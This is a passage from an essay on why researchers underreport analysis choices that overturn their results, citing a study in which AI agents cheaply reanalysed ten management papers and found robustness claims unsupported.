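Disclosure mostly benefits people other than the author, who bears most of the burden. Suppose a table of configurations takes an author two days and saves each of 30 later research groups half a day. The field saves 13 days overall, but the author loses two and may have a less impressive abstract.

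Competition further discourages disclosure. If two authors with equally fragile results compete for the last place at a conference and only one discloses a reversal, a reviewer who takes silence at face value will prefer the other paper. If both disclose, neither has an advantage and readers learn more. But each author does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. A checklist that applies to everyone can solve this problem, which good intentions alone can't.

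Reviewers also have little incentive to check for missing configurations, because checking takes hours and a reviewer who overlooks one rarely suffers for it. Asking for a clear winner is easier, and it encourages authors to hide the configurations that reverse the result.

Voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to be working well in published papers. Gao and Xiao had AI agents run a multiverse analysis on each of ten papers from a leading management journal. They reproduced the main estimate in all ten, but the choices most able to overturn the conclusions were largely missing from the text. In five papers, the authors explicitly told readers that the result was robust, but their own data didn't support this.

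These ten papers aren't a random sample, and the results depend on an AI agent's judgement of which options were valid. Gao and Xiao kept the papers anonymous to protect the authors' reputations, and they stress that a result's sensitivity to a defensible choice isn't evidence of misconduct. These precautions suggest that authors have some reason to fear disclosure.

Cheap reanalysis could change authors' incentives. The agents' work cost a median of $56 per paper, so an author who hides a reversal runs a growing risk that someone else will find it. But Bertran and colleagues warn that the same tools make it cheaper to search for a favourable configuration, and readers can't see an unreported search. The risk of exposure is also lower in fields where checking a result means rerunning expensive models, unless authors publish the outputs.
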